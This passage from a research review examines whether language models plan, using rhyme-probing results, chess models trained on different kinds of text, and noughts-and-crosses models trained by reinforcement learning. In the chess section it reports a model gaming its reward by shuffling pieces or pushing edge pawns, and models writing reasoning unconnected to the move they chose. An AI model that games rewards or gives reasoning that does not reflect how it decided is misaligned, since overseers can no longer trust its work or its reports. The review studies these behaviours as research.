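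The other models apparently attend to the last word of the first line when they reach the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in Qwen3, where features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first. Probes can therefore detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break even though the model uses a different copy of it.

The positive result comes from only five pairs of prompts, with success rates from 40% to 90%. A second method, which added the average difference between two rhyme schemes to the activations, supported it with success rates of 85% to 95%. But neither method shows that Gemma had chosen a particular word or written the line to lead up to it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The negative results are also limited, because a model that can look back for a rhyme when needed gains little from storing it in advance.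 It might still plan in a task where looking back is not enough.

### Chess moves and the reasoning written before them

Chess makes it easier to judge a language model's plans because the chess engine Stockfish can score the model's moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* trained the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, on different kinds of chess text. The paper then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for tasks such as choosing a good move or listing the legal ones.

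One kind of text gave only the best move. Another gave the best line, with four to six moves alternating between the players, and the resulting change in Stockfish's evaluation. A third was a tree search written out in English, in which a program listed candidate moves, followed the replies, dropped bad lines and chose the best move. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning. Move rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. Another language model scored the reasoning from 1 to 10.

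| Main training text | Training tokens | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out tree search | 15 million | 67% | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| Best move | 15 million | 93% | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| Best line | 15 million | 85% | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| Best move, with other chess text | 60 million | 98% | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Best line, with other chess text | 60 million | 93% | 0.75 | 5.1 |

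Imitating a written search did not teach the model to search well. Its moves scored barely above the 0.5 expected from random legal moves. In a separate test, a small model soon predicted 71% of the tokens in the search transcripts with near certainty, compared with 29% for the best-move text. Most of the transcript text was stock phrases that are easy to memorise. The comparison also favours short answers, because a fixed number of tokens covers far more positions when each answer is about four tokens long.

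The models trained mainly on best moves played well, but their reasoning often had little to do with the move. In one example, the model discussed moving its king and activating its rooks, then answered with b2 to b3, a move it had never mentioned. The paper suggests that the model may be justifying a move it has "already decided". If so, the forward passes choose the move and the written reasoning is not a search. Changing the reasoning and checking whether the move changes would test this more directly than a score from another model.

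Models trained on best lines kept their reasoning more consistent with their moves. According to the paper, this is because they learned how positions change and how to evaluate them, as a planner would need to. But the overall reasoning score, which also covers efficiency and usefulness, stayed high only in the larger run. In the smaller run, it fell from 4.2 to 2.4 during reinforcement learning. That model also learned to earn rewards easily by pushing a pawn on the edge of the board or shuffling the king or a rook, which made up 64% of its moves.

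The strongest model, trained on both large sets, reached an average rank of 0.83. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, which had no special chess training in this study, reached 0.66. But the specialised model found only 14.8% of the checkmates on the unusual boards that Mészáros and colleagues designed, while gpt-oss-120b found 78.3%. The specialised model's skill depended much more on familiar positions, as we would expect if it relied mainly on learned patterns.

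### Noughts and crosses under reinforcement learning

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to play noughts and crosses. The game is small enough for a program to find the best moves in every position. Each model had to write its reasoning before its move. The trained models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format.

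Some of that accuracy is luck, because several moves may be equally good. Nagar and Tan therefore calculated

skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model's accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves, which gives a skill of 40%. In positions with one or two legal moves, its accuracy was 83.1%, but random legal moves achieved 76.0%, so its skill was only 30%.

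Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to exploit information already explicit in the prompt. Drawing the board with characters instead of describing it in words reduced the best model's accuracy from 73% to 44%. The models also chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time. Even before training, probes could perfectly decode whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They identified strategic situations, such as having to block a winning move, less accurately, and training the models did not improve that accuracy.

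Three points weaken the evidence for pattern exploitation. A perfect player could also choose different moves on mirrored boards if several moves were equally good. The models performed about as well when training had excluded every rotated and mirrored version of the test boards, so they had not simply memorised positions. The probes read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed any calculation in the text, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge.

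In a patching experiment, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from the first board to the second at the point where the model gives its answer. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model gave the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The model has probably already chosen a move by that layer, so the result would be the same whether it had looked ahead or recognised a pattern.

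### From fixed boards to open-ended text

In language models, as in chess and Sokoban networks, finding a plan inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it. Language models can also benefit from extra computation, as those networks do, but they store much of their progress as text instead of in a grid of activations. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning partly resembles AlphaZero's training loop, in that extra computation finds good answers and training makes them more likely. But AlphaZero trains its network to give the search's result directly, while a language model learns to produce the reasoning as well as the answer, and need not learn to answer without it.

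The methods for finding plans are harder to transfer to language models. In Sokoban, researchers could look for a box's next direction on the square where the box would be. Text has no such fixed places. Even for the same couplets, the relevant rhyme information is at the line break in one model and on the previous word in another. Researchers also need to know which future action to probe for, and this is harder for a poem, which can continue in many ways, than for a chess puzzle with one winning line.

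It is also hard to tell whether a language model evaluates its plans, because there is no known best move to compare them with. In chess, researchers can use Stockfish to confirm that a sacrifice wins, then check whether a network prefers it for that reason. They have no similar standard for judging whether "rabbit" ends a line of poetry better than "habit". They can show that a planned word affects the line, but they can't easily show that the model chose the word by predicting how good the line would be.

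Chess and Sokoban networks also have a single objective, while a language model's task changes with its prompt, and its planning may change too. The Sokoban network uses the same few kernels to build routes on every level, but Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms in language models for choosing "an" and for completing a rhyme. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. Evidence that a model plans its rhymes is therefore weak evidence about how it would choose actions as an agent.
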